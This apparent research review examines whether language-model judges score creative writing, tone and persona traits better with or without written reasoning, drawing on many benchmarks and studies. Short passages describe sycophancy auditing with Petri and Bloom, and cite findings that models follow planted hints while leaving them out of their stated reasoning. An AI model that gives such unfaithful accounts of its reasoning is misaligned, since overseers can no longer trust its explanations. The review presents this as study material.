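A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning. A single-token judge reads both stories and outputs only A or B. A reasoning judge writes an analysis before picking A or B. It learned to do this from rationales written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model.

The Bradley-Terry and single-token judges both reached 78% accuracy, while the reasoning judge reached 72%. On 2,480 pairs, the reasoning judge gave about 150 more wrong answers than either of the others, far more than chance would explain. Increasing model size mainly helped the reasoning judges, which started lower and improved to 74%. The smallest single-token judges, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, did about as well as the larger ones.

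Fein and colleagues conclude that sequential reasoning adds "textual noise" to judgments of narrative quality. Another explanation is that their judge saw GPT-4.1's analysis before each verdict in training but had to rely on its own in the test. The TRACT judge had the same problem until it went through a second stage of training on analyses by a model like itself. LitBench's judges did not have this second stage.

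GPT-4.1 also wasn't especially good at predicting Reddit users' preferences. When Fein and colleagues prompted it to judge the test pairs itself, it picked the winner 70.2% of the time. If it was told the winner before writing the training rationales, it was also justifying a known answer, which may not teach a model well how to find one. The drop from 78% to 72% is therefore good evidence against imitating a stronger model's reasoning on this task, but weaker evidence against reasoning in general.

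Comparing the ten untrained models in the study can't show whether reasoning before rating helps, because the prompt told all of them to explain before choosing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 73.1%. DeepSeek-R1, which has built-in reasoning, scored 71.0%, and DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model but lacks built-in reasoning, scored 70.0%, a difference of about 25 pairs. Verdicts were more accurate when the explanations discussed the plot, but pairs with an obvious difference in plot may be easier to judge.

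### What stands behind the 81.8%

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, to test taste with objective differences removed. Two creative-writing instructors drafted briefs in 51 categories, from poetry and fan fiction to product manuals, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every brief. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the brief, and 11 trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative). A pair of responses went into the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too different. The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

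The pairs can't have been closely matched for length. The preferred English texts had a standard deviation in length of 1,802, against 593 for the rejected ones, so the difference in length within pairs must have a standard deviation of at least 1,209. A preference for long texts could therefore still help or harm a judge somewhat.

Ying and colleagues tested seven reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. In their abstract, they report 81.8% accuracy for reward models that reason, compared with 52.7% for those that output only a number. The table gives the accuracy of all seven.

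| Reward model | Output | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Number only | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Number only | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Number only | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Number only | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning, then verdict | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning, then verdict | 62.5% | 62.6% |
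| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning, then verdict | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The 81.8% is one model's result in one language, while the 52.7% is an average over four models and two languages. Averaged the same way, the three reasoning models score about 65%, so the gap is 12 points instead of 29. Without RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, the gap shrinks to about 5 points, because the other two reasoning models average 58.1%. That is lower than the 59.1% average of RM-Mistral-7B, which writes no reasoning.

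The two smaller reasoning models both have about 7 billion parameters and belong to the RM-R1 series, yet their English scores are 25 points apart. Reasoning alone therefore can't explain why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B did so well at this task. Judging by their names, the two models started from different versions of Qwen, an open Chinese model.

Some of the figures also need checking. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Unrelated models are unlikely to match so closely, so one row is probably a copying error. Leaving out both rows raises the average for number-only models to 54.7%, which doesn't change the overall result. The paper's text also gives the best Chinese result for a reasoning model as 64.5%, but the table gives 73.3%.

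Ying and colleagues also had 14 general-purpose models choose between the texts, and their accuracy averaged 53.9%. Models with built-in reasoning had no visible advantage, and the correlation between reasoning capability and accuracy was 0.08. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model without built-in reasoning, was the most accurate in English at 68.7%. OpenAI's o3, set to high reasoning effort, got 48.1%.

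The correlation depends on which models count as reasoning models. Ying and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini in the standard group, although both reason before answering. Reclassifying these two as reasoning models gives English averages of 55.3% for reasoning models and 55.7% for the rest. Reclassifying Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons first, changes the averages to 56.6% and 54.0%. Neither gap means much, since the models come from several companies and differ in far more than reasoning. The prompt also asked every judge to justify its choice, so the study had no true score-only condition.

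### Why the two benchmarks can both be right

Fein and colleagues came close to varying only whether the judge reasons, since their single-token and reasoning judges learned from the same pairs and made the same kind of choice. In WritingPreferenceBench, the models that reason also differ from the others in architecture and training data. They were built to compare two texts, while the others rate each text alone and output only a number. This difference in task may also affect the results, because the small judges that Wang and colleagues tested often needed reasoning for direct comparisons but not for separate scores.

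LitBench also shows that a model can judge creative writing fairly well without generating any text. Its best Bradley-Terry judge outputs only a number, like the four weak models in WritingPreferenceBench, and reached 78% accuracy. However, Fein and colleagues trained it on tens of thousands of choices by the same community whose votes it had to predict, while Ying and colleagues used off-the-shelf reward models. One of those, AceMath-7B, comes from a project on mathematical reasoning, so its near-chance average on creative writing is not very surprising.

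These results could be reconciled if reasoning helps a judge apply general criteria to a taste it hasn't learned, but makes its judgments worse once training has taught it that taste directly. However, only one model provides evidence that reasoning helps with an unlearned taste. A much better test would be to have RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B choose A or B without reasoning first on the same 1,800 pairs. If it still scored near 80%, the score would be due to its training rather than its reasoning.

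The human judgments used as references also differ. Upvotes reflect what many Reddit readers enjoyed, along with whatever else makes people vote, while the annotators in WritingPreferenceBench applied a rubric after eight hours of training. Even a good predictor of upvotes is only a modest guide to what other readers prefer. When Fein and colleagues had their best judge rank new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, crowd workers preferred the top-ranked story to the bottom-ranked one 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%.

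### Formality, politeness and empathy

Few researchers have directly compared score-only and reason-first ratings of tone. For formality and politeness, *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) comes closest to such a comparison. It examines automatic ratings of how far a rewritten sentence has moved towards a target style. Its new test set has 500 rewrites that make a text more formal, polite, persuasive, catchy or positive, or less toxic. Three crowd workers rated each rewrite from 1 to 5, and Llama 3 70B's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.63 with the workers' ratings. On five older datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.62.

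The researchers also varied the prompts, including one version that asked for an explanation of the scores, and none of the variations changed their conclusions about which rating method works best. However, the methods were often far apart. On one collection of simplified texts, Llama 3's correlation was 0.59 and the alternative method's was close to zero. Asking for an explanation could have shifted Llama 3's correlation by 0.05 in either direction without changing that ranking, so the result rules out only a large effect.

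Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had experts, crowd workers and three language models rate 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. The raters answered 21 questions from four rating schemes, including whether a reply expresses warmth or compassion and how far it would make the other person feel understood. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another (median weighted kappas of 0.60 and 0.58).

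Kumar and colleagues tested a prompt with worked examples and one with instructions to reason step by step. Their main results use the prompt with examples, so the high agreement shows that a judge can rate empathy well without being told to reason. But Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before answering even without such instructions, so the results don't show that reasoning is useless.

Agreement among the experts depended heavily on how the question was worded. They agreed well on whether a reply tries to explore the other person's experiences (0.76) and poorly on whether it communicates an understanding of them (0.29). The model tended to agree more with the experts on questions where they agreed more with one another (Pearson correlation 0.67 across the 21 questions). Asking a judge for a longer analysis probably can't help much when three experts interpret the question differently, but replacing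 the question with one about something visible in the text might help.

A result on a related task counts against reasoning. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's scores with people's in experiments on social judgments about robots. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 sometimes skipped the reasoning or wrote it after the score. When the researchers explicitly told it to give reasons first, its correlation with people in the first experiment was 0.15 lower than without reasoning. The model is old and the task wasn't rating a text's tone, but the problem with the prompt shows why anyone who runs this comparison should check where the reasons appear in the output.

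Without good tests to guide them, researchers choose a format by habit or precedent. *EmoLLM* (2026) uses a judge that rates a user's message with only a number, from 1 (highly distressed) to 5 (clearly positive). *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) requires a step-by-step justification before the judge rates qualities such as empathetic understanding, and cites earlier work on judges in general to support this. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) has Gemini 3 Flash rate emails for empathy and formality on a scale of 1 to 7, in a fixed data format. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) gets a warmth score and two others from GPT-4o in one reply, using a prompt with examples for each band of the scale. Scores from these four judges would be hard to compare even if they had all rated the same texts.

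### Scoring traits in model-written text

Researchers who alter a model's personality need to measure how strongly a trait shows in its writing. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors popularized one approach. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity associated with a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Researchers add more or less of the vector while the model writes, which should strengthen or weaken the trait, and a judge then scores the output.

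Several of these studies use GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. *Steering at the Source* (2026) prompts it for a number and averages the values of the 20 most likely tokens at that position, weighted by their probabilities. This is a score-only approach, so the judge writes no analysis beforehand that could narrow the probability distribution. The method suits steering experiments, where a slight increase in a vector's strength may move the average score by only a few points.

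The human checks on such judges are easy to pass because they compare texts that the judge scored very differently. For *Steering at the Source*, three people each looked at 10 pairs of texts per persona, with one text scored above 80 for the trait and the other between 10 and 30. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used pairs with one score below 20 and one above 70, and describes its human ratings as similar to those in the original persona vectors work.

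A judge that agrees with readers on extreme pairs may still often disagree with them on texts in the middle of the scale. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at only 0.6 with readers' impressions, and both follow a normal distribution. A reader would agree with the judge's ordering 94% of the time for two texts that the judge scores three standard deviations apart, but only 55% of the time for two texts a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Ten pairs is also a small sample, since a judge that matched a reader on all 10 could still have a true agreement rate as low as 74%. A score-only judge and a reason-first judge would probably both pass a check on ten extreme pairs, so that check can't help anyone choose between them.

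*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) describes a more demanding check, in which two people rated 120 responses, 30 for each of four personas, taken from different steering settings. They agreed with each other 94.8% of the time and with the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, 78.55% of the time on average. The paper treats this as grounds for confidence in the judge. But the 16-point gap means the judge couldn't stand in for a third reader, and it is large enough to test whether a written analysis would narrow it.

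Other studies check one model's ratings against another's. *PERSONA* (2026) uses three judge models from different companies to score both ends of each Big Five trait from 0 to 100. All three judges' scores rose as the steering became stronger, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the result. All three could still be reacting to the same surface feature, such as many exclamation marks in the "extraverted" replies. Only human readers could show whether the replies seem more extraverted to people.

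*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1-mini with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to score 53 traits. On three test traits, the two judges' scores followed similar curves as the steering increased. Since gpt-oss-20b has built-in reasoning and GPT-4.1-mini doesn't, this may be an accidental comparison of judging with and without reasoning. If so, reasoning made little difference to the overall shape of the curves. The researchers compared the judges only with each other on these texts, so the curves can't show which judge was closer to human readers' ratings.

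### Petri and Bloom

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model, the auditor, to hold a long conversation with the model under test. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on several dozen dimensions. Most concern safety, but the list in Safety Research's *Scorer* includes some that resemble personality traits, such as unprompted sycophancy, unprompted positive affect and being fun or funny to talk to.

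The judge writes out its scores and does not rely on token probabilities. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, it produces a score and a written justification for each dimension and cites numbered messages as evidence. The description does not specify whether the score or the justification comes first, so it is unclear whether the justification influences the score. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* adds that the judge justifies only scores above 1, so it gives no explanation for the many dimensions on which it finds nothing.

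Petri's developers advise caution in interpreting its scores. Meridian Labs recommends comparing runs instead of relying on absolute scores, which is sensible if judges are consistently too harsh or too lenient. Safety Research tells anyone who adds a dimension to read a sample of transcripts and check the scores by hand. At the launch, Anthropic called the evaluation "both very provisional and extremely valuable" and recommended reading transcripts alongside the metrics. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), three judges from different companies scored every transcript, giving 1,086 sets of scores for each model tested. Using three judges reduces dependence on any one of them, but it doesn't compare their scores with human ratings.

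*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates many test conversations about a single behaviour, such as flattery or growing steadily more peppy, and scores how strongly the behaviour appears from 1 to 10. The team scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 judge models with their own scores. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The team notes that they had refined the prompts around these two models' mistakes, which probably helped both models. Opus agreed best with the human scores at the two ends of the scale.

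Gupta and colleagues did vary reasoning, but they measured consistency, by having judges score the same transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score. GPT-5's scores varied a good deal, and they varied more without extended reasoning. The two conditions appear to have used separately generated transcripts, which may explain some of that difference. A judge can also give consistent scores that disagree with human readers, as Beluga-13B's story ratings showed.

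Reasoning effort also affected which models seemed to favour themselves most. Gupta and colleagues tested four Claude models for self-preference, with the evaluator set to four levels of reasoning effort. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are the same and 0 when there is no agreement among them. W was 0.38 when they changed reasoning effort, 0.66 when they changed the number of examples and 0.63 when they changed the length of the conversation. But the evaluator in Bloom also invents the scenarios and plays the user, so more reasoning could have changed the conversations as well as the judgments.

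Petri lets users rescore saved transcripts without running the conversations again, which Meridian Labs suggests for comparing judge models. A researcher could also use this feature to give one judge the same transcripts with a score-only prompt and a reason-first prompt, then compare both sets of scores with human labels. Forty labelled transcripts would be enough to detect only a large difference. Several hundred, including many from the middle of the scale, would make a fair test.

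## When deliberation helps a judge and when it hurts

Some newer models let the user switch their built-in reasoning on and off, so the same model can judge the same texts under the same prompt with and without reasoning first. This is a cleaner test than comparing models from different companies. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran this test on three small Qwen3 models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. Each model chose the better of two answers from RewardBench and saw every pair in both orders.

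Thinking raised the 4B judge's average accuracy by about 10.5 points. On a sample from a 23-language version of the benchmark, the average rose from 75.57% to 84.45%.

| Category | Without thinking | With thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.95% | 93.85% | −0.10 |
| Chat Hard | 56.47% | 67.34% | +10.87 |
| Safety | 78.58% | 83.01% | +4.43 |
| Reasoning | 73.29% | 93.61% | +20.32 |
| Average | 75.57% | 84.45% | +8.88 |

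The Reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code, accounts for 57% of the gain, and Chat Hard for another 31%. The score on ordinary chat did not rise, but it was already 94%, which left little room for improvement.

Very little of this concerns subjective attributes. Chat Hard includes answers that are eloquent but wrong or that solve a slightly different problem from the user's, so the judge has to notice a mistake. Jayarao and colleagues' rubrics for the benchmark mention tone only in passing, for example the politeness of a refusal, and one excludes decorative style from the judgment. The comparison is good evidence that thinking helps small models find errors, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether thinking helps them judge warmth or extraversion.

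On Safety, a rubric describing a good refusal raised the 4B judge's English accuracy from 84.19% to 95.34%, while thinking raised it to 87.70%. Jayarao and colleagues describe the rubric's advantage as consistent across model sizes, but the rubric lowered the 0.6B judge's accuracy from 47.77% to 43.99%. For rating warmth, a good definition may help more than extra thinking, as the results with rubrics in SAGE also suggested.

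### Judging one criterion at a time

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer to style. Its judges see an image, a question about it and two answers, and decide which answer is better on a single criterion. For open-ended questions, the criteria are completeness, use of visual detail, factual accuracy, clarity, and creativity and expressiveness. Nine doctoral students gave the human verdicts. The table gives the judges' average accuracy across criteria.

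| Judge | Open-ended, no thinking | Open-ended, thinking | Reasoning tasks, no thinking | Reasoning tasks, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.09% | 61.04% | 61.96% | 65.85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.16% | 60.61% | 56.92% | 70.70% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.49% | 64.88% | 71.42% | 73.88% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.36% | 65.10% | 71.37% | 69.82% |

Both 8B judges improved with thinking, while the larger ones gained little. Xiong and colleagues note that Qwen3-VL-32B got slightly worse on open-ended items, but its drop of 0.61 points is about 6 verdicts in 1,000 and could easily be chance.

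The standard prompt requires a detailed justification before the verdict, so even the "no thinking" judges reasoned in writing. The two Qwen3-VL versions were also trained differently, while InternVL3.5 uses the same weights with and without thinking. The 8B version of InternVL3.5 gained only 1.95 points on open-ended items, so some of Qwen's larger gain may come from the difference in training.

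Thinking had a much larger effect on whether the small judges could tell the criteria apart. In 206 of the open-ended items, the annotators preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a different one. Qwen3-VL-8B gave different verdicts on at least one such pair of criteria in 34% of these items without thinking and 67% with it, close to the 69% that the 32B model reached without thinking. Psychologists call this failure to separate qualities the halo effect, where one good quality influences judgments of the rest. It can affect personality ratings too, since a judge that favours a writer may rate them higher on agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness alike.

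Asking about every criterion in one prompt made the halo worse for GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning. Its rate on the same 206 items fell from 66% to 39%. The rates for GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering, fell by 2 to 6 points. Reasoning first may therefore help somewhat when a prompt asks for all five traits at once, though Gemini's rate fell 19 points on the reasoning tasks.

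On creativity and expressiveness, the criterion closest to style, GPT-4o scored highest among the commercial models, at 76.2%. The models that reason before answering did worse: o4-mini scored 69.4%, o3 63.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 62.2% and GPT-5 58.6%. But on factual accuracy, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all beat GPT-4o. These models differ in much besides reasoning, but the split is what one would expect if reasoning helps a judge more with checking facts than with judging style.

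### Checking, glancing and getting distracted

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar split among text-only tasks. They ran Qwen3 models of three sizes in reasoning and non-reasoning modes on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, but it helped little in safety and knowledge and sometimes made judgments worse there. As in the previous study, the non-reasoning judges wrote a short explanation before judging.

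They then looked at individual verdicts and describe three patterns:

- Reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something. One question turned on how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is 8, because there are seven multiples of 7 and 49 counts twice. The reasoning judge did the sum and picked the right answer, while the non-reasoning judge preferred a wrong one with fuller explanations.
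- Reasoning is redundant when surface cues settle the matter. Both judges rejected the claim that copper oxide makes Mars red.
- Reasoning hurts when it brings in irrelevant considerations. On a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the reasoning judge marked the better answer down for not explaining why one tuning fork is preferable to another.

Zhang and colleagues did not count how often each pattern occurs, and none of their benchmarks has a category for tone or personality, so we can only guess whether the patterns apply to rating those qualities.

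Formality ratings seem the most likely to benefit from checking the text. A judge can go through an email for contractions, slang and forms of address, and may find that a stiff opening is followed by a chatty middle. A careful search could also help with a long interview if the evidence for a trait is in only two or three passages.

The judge doesn't need to search the message about the covered shift, because the thanks and the good wishes are explicit. An analysis can do little more than repeat them, and it could even hurt by sharpening the score distribution.

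Reasoning could distract a judge from the trait it is rating. A judge rating how conscientious the firefighter in the Kent State interviews is might give a high score because firefighters have to be disciplined. It might also take a point off the thank-you message for effort because the message is only two sentences long. Both reasons sound sensible, but the first relies on a stereotype and the second is about length.

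Irony can hide a message's tone. "Thanks so much for covering my shift" is a complaint when sent to a colleague who never turned up, and a judge that knows about the absence may still need to think to connect it to the message. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, reports that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, where the model's first reading tended to be too literal. It hurt on some other kinds of question where the first intuition was sometimes right.

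Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, called a router, to decide for each text whether to reason. For one pair of Llama-based judges, reasoning on every text gave 79.93% accuracy and used 4.12 times as much compute as never reasoning. The router reached 80.87% with 2.89 times as much. It could beat constant reasoning only because reasoning had turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones.

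Zhang and colleagues asked the Qwen3 judges whether they needed to reason and got a yes more than 99% of the time, so the answers were no use for choosing when to reason. A router that decides when to reason about warmth or extraversion would need training on texts that people had already rated. Its developers would first have to find out whether reasoning helps on any identifiable group of those texts.

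### Working out what other people think

Working out what someone believes, wants or feels is closer to judging personality. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three multiple-choice tests of this ability. ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states, ToMATO covers those of speakers in a conversation, and HiToM covers nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla knows.

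| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | 0.674 | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.775 |
| ToMATO | 0.705 | 0.648 | 0.732 | 0.714 |
| HiToM | 0.558 | 0.481 | 0.586 | 0.680 |

Among both the GPT and DeepSeek models, the reasoning models did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO. ToMATO is the test most like judging a person from an interview, so this is mild evidence against reasoning before rating. However, ToMATO involves choosing among stated options, which is a different task from placing someone on a scale.

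Gong and colleagues also argue that long reasoning causes failure. On HiToM, most of DeepSeek-R1's errors came in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and o3's accuracy fell from 0.838 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.693 at the highest. However, the researchers generally limited output to 2,048 tokens, which is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, so many of the long responses may have failed because they were cut off before reaching an answer.

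That would also explain why stopping Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and forcing an answer raised its HiToM accuracy from 0.481 to 0.706. It scored only 0.558 without thinking, so a moderate amount of thinking seems to have helped. On ToMATO, where responses were less often that long, the best limit brought Qwen3-32B to 0.728, no better than its score without thinking.

Other research suggests that reasoning can go on too long. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), performance often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work in which the best length of reasoning shrinks as models become more capable. This is consistent with the small gains that Xiong and colleagues found for the larger judges they tested. A one-line rating of a short message probably needs little reasoning, if any.

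### Does reasoning only repeat what the model already believed?

One explanation for reasoning's poor record on subjective tasks is that training has already fixed how a model judges them, and its reasoning only spells out that judgment. Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, using six models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT families. The models labelled online comments, 100 for each task, with any of seven groups of emotions or any of six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and authority.

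Every prompt began with examples of correctly labelled texts. In the reasoning version, each example also included an expert's explanation, and the model wrote its own explanation before labelling the new text. The researchers also estimated the model's prior, meaning how it would label texts without learning anything from the examples. To do this, they collected its answers after scrambled examples, in which the texts, labels and explanations were drawn independently. A furious comment might come with the label "joy" and an unrelated explanation.

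They then measured how similar the normal answers were to the human labels and to the prior. One of their measures is the Jaccard score, the number of labels two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose people label a comment as anger and sadness, and the model labels it as anger and fear whether the examples are genuine or scrambled. The model's answer with genuine examples then has a Jaccard score of 1/3 with the human labels (one shared label out of three) and 1 with its prior, the answer it gives with scrambled examples. If this happens across many texts, genuine examples do little to move the model towards the human labels.

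For the larger and newer models, the normal answers were much closer to the prior than to the human labels, and reasoning did not improve these models' accuracy much. The smallest model improved a great deal on emotions, but reasoning brought no improvement on morality.

The experiment doesn't test whether the models ignored the text, because they read the real comment in both conditions and only the examples changed. Changing the examples barely affected what the models counted as anger or loyalty. A judge can have a fixed standard for warmth and still read each message closely.

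There are two other reasons for caution. Two sets of answers from the same model will share its quirks, so they should resemble each other more than they resemble the labels of people who often disagree among themselves. Scrambling the examples also had some effect. Human checkers found that GPT-4o mini's moral labels followed from its stated reasoning 87% of the time with genuine examples and 48% of the time with scrambled ones.

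The explanation also accounts better for reasoning failing to improve scores than for reasoning lowering them. Chochlakis and colleagues found the same pull towards the prior in prompts without reasoning, so reasoning failed to overcome it but did not create it. To lower scores, reasoning would have to strengthen the prior. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes something like this in models that search for information. In some cases, thinking called up a strong belief about part of the question, and the model then searched for confirmation of it. No one appears to have shown this in a model that judges personality.

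Asking for reasons did little to reduce the inflated ratings in the Kent State interviews, possibly because of a fixed stereotype of how an agreeable person sounds. Rated examples helped the small judge models in Shan and colleagues' study, and they may reduce the inflation more than asking for reasons.

### Judgments that are hard to put into words

Another explanation, which Zhu and colleagues gave for personality, is that some judgments depend on too many small cues for a judge to name. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this by giving AI models versions of six psychology tasks on which deliberation makes people do worse.

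Reasoning clearly hurt models' performance on three of the tasks: deciding whether new strings of letters follow the same hidden grammar as a set of examples, recognising faces, and learning categories that contain exceptions. In the largest gap, o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o, though differences in the two models' training may account for some of this. The effects were mixed on the other three tasks, so reasoning clearly hurt models on only about half of the tasks where deliberation hurts people.

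The grammar task shows how the explanation could work. Strings from the same grammar resemble one another in many small ways, and a model can respond to the overall resemblance without stating a rule. When it tries to state a rule, it may produce a simple but incorrect one, such as "the strings never end in T". In this task, unlike in the Kent State interviews, the researchers know that the material contains the pattern.

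The best-known human evidence comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). In their first study, 49 students rated strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than those who didn't. In a second study, 243 students evaluated college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

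Wilson and Schooler propose a separate mechanism for each kind of deliberation. People who analyse their reasons may fix on poor criteria and base their choice on them. A student might say a jam is good because it is chunky, since chunkiness is easier to put into words than taste. Rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike, because each has some good and some bad points.

A reader commenting on *Thinking Too Much*, a forum post about the study, fairly objects that if the experts judged the jams without analysing their reasons, students who do analyse theirs will naturally agree with them less. The same applies to language models. A quick score may best match warmth ratings based on ordinary readers' first impressions, while a judge that works through a rubric may come closer to trained raters who did the same.

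*Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* (Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, 1990) reports a similar effect with faces. Participants watched a video of a bank robbery, and some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face. In the first experiment, 38% of those who wrote a description later picked the right man from a line-up, compared with 64% of the others.

This finding has been replicated, but the effect was smaller than the original 26 percentage points and depended on timing. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) coordinated a replication in more than 20 laboratories. Describing the face lowered correct identification by about 4 points when participants did it straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, and by about 16 points when they did it after a delay, just before the line-up.

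### From jam and faces to personality in text

Neither set of human studies asked participants to judge personality from writing, and the face study is the less relevant of the two. Its participants had to rely on memory, and their own descriptions could interfere with what they remembered. A language model still has the whole text in its prompt when it gives the score, although its analysis can draw attention away from parts of that text.

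The jam study's account of poor criteria applies more easily to language models. A judge that writes "uses exclamation marks" may then give too much weight to exclamation marks, just as the student gave too much weight to chunkiness. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations.

The course study suggests that structured reasoning risks bunching scores in the middle. If a judge rates nine statements about every writer, most writers will get a mixture of high and low marks, which may average out to similar scores. PsyCoT's gains on Essays suggest that this did little harm there, but high-or-low labels could hide some bunching, so a study of continuous scores would be a better test.

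All of this assumes that the first impression is good. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) state this assumption explicitly for people. They accept that changing an attitude after thinking about reasons isn't harmful in itself, and may even leave someone better informed. Their argument that it can do harm depends on people often forming satisfactory preferences when left to themselves.

Language models judge well without reasoning on some tasks but not on others. LitBench's trained judges predicted readers' votes well without reasoning, so reasoning could make their predictions worse. In the Kent State interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini judged so poorly without reasoning that there was little accuracy to lose.

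## Whether the stated reasons are what moved the score

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the model's reasoning. Suppose a judge gives the message about the covered shift a 4 for warmth and explains that the writer thanks a colleague and wishes the colleague's mother well. Most readers would find that explanation convincing. If changing the signature from "Emily" to "Greg" lowers the score but the explanation stays the same, the explanation leaves out something that affected the score.

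Reading a rationale shows only whether it is convincing. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), for example, an evaluator checks whether a judge's rationale gives a specific, substantive reason why the chosen answer is better. A judge that picked the right answer because it was longer could pass by naming a real mistake in the other answer. To find out what moved a verdict, a researcher has to change something and ask for the verdict again.

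Researchers have run such tests on stories, summaries, factual answers and classroom transcripts, but apparently not on personality scores. Applying the results to ratings of extraversion or warmth therefore means extrapolating from other tasks.

### What a rationale can cause

An explain-after rationale comes too late to cause its score, but it can still be faithful. If the thanks made a 4 more likely and also led the model to write about the thanks, the rationale names a real cause. But because the model already has the score when it writes the rationale, it can give reasons that fit a 4 even if something else produced the score. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer.

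*PersonalBench* (2026), which tests how well models imitate a person's writing, has a judge check each text for five style traits. For each trait, the judge first answers yes or no, then gives a short quotation as evidence. The quotation can show that the text contains a sign of the trait, but not that the judge relied on it.

In the reason-first format, the analysis can influence the score without mentioning everything that shaped the analysis. The name "Emily" might make the model more likely to open with "a caring, affectionate note", and the name "Greg" with "a polite, practical note". The score then follows from the analysis, but the analysis never mentions the name. The name can also affect the score directly, because it is still in the prompt when the model chooses the score.

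Two studies of question answering established this kind of test. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that models steered towards an answer wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning what had steered them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often followed planted hints but rarely mentioned them.

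### Testing a warmth rating

To test whether an irrelevant cue matters, a researcher could change the author's name:

1. Take 100 messages and make two copies of each, identical except for the signature, "Emily" or "Greg".
2. Have the judge rate every copy with the same prompt, and record the mean of its score distribution.
3. Subtract the "Greg" score from the "Emily" score for each message, and average the differences.
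4. Rate one set of copies again without changing anything, to see how large a difference chance produces.
5. Count how often the rationales mention the name or the writer's apparent gender.

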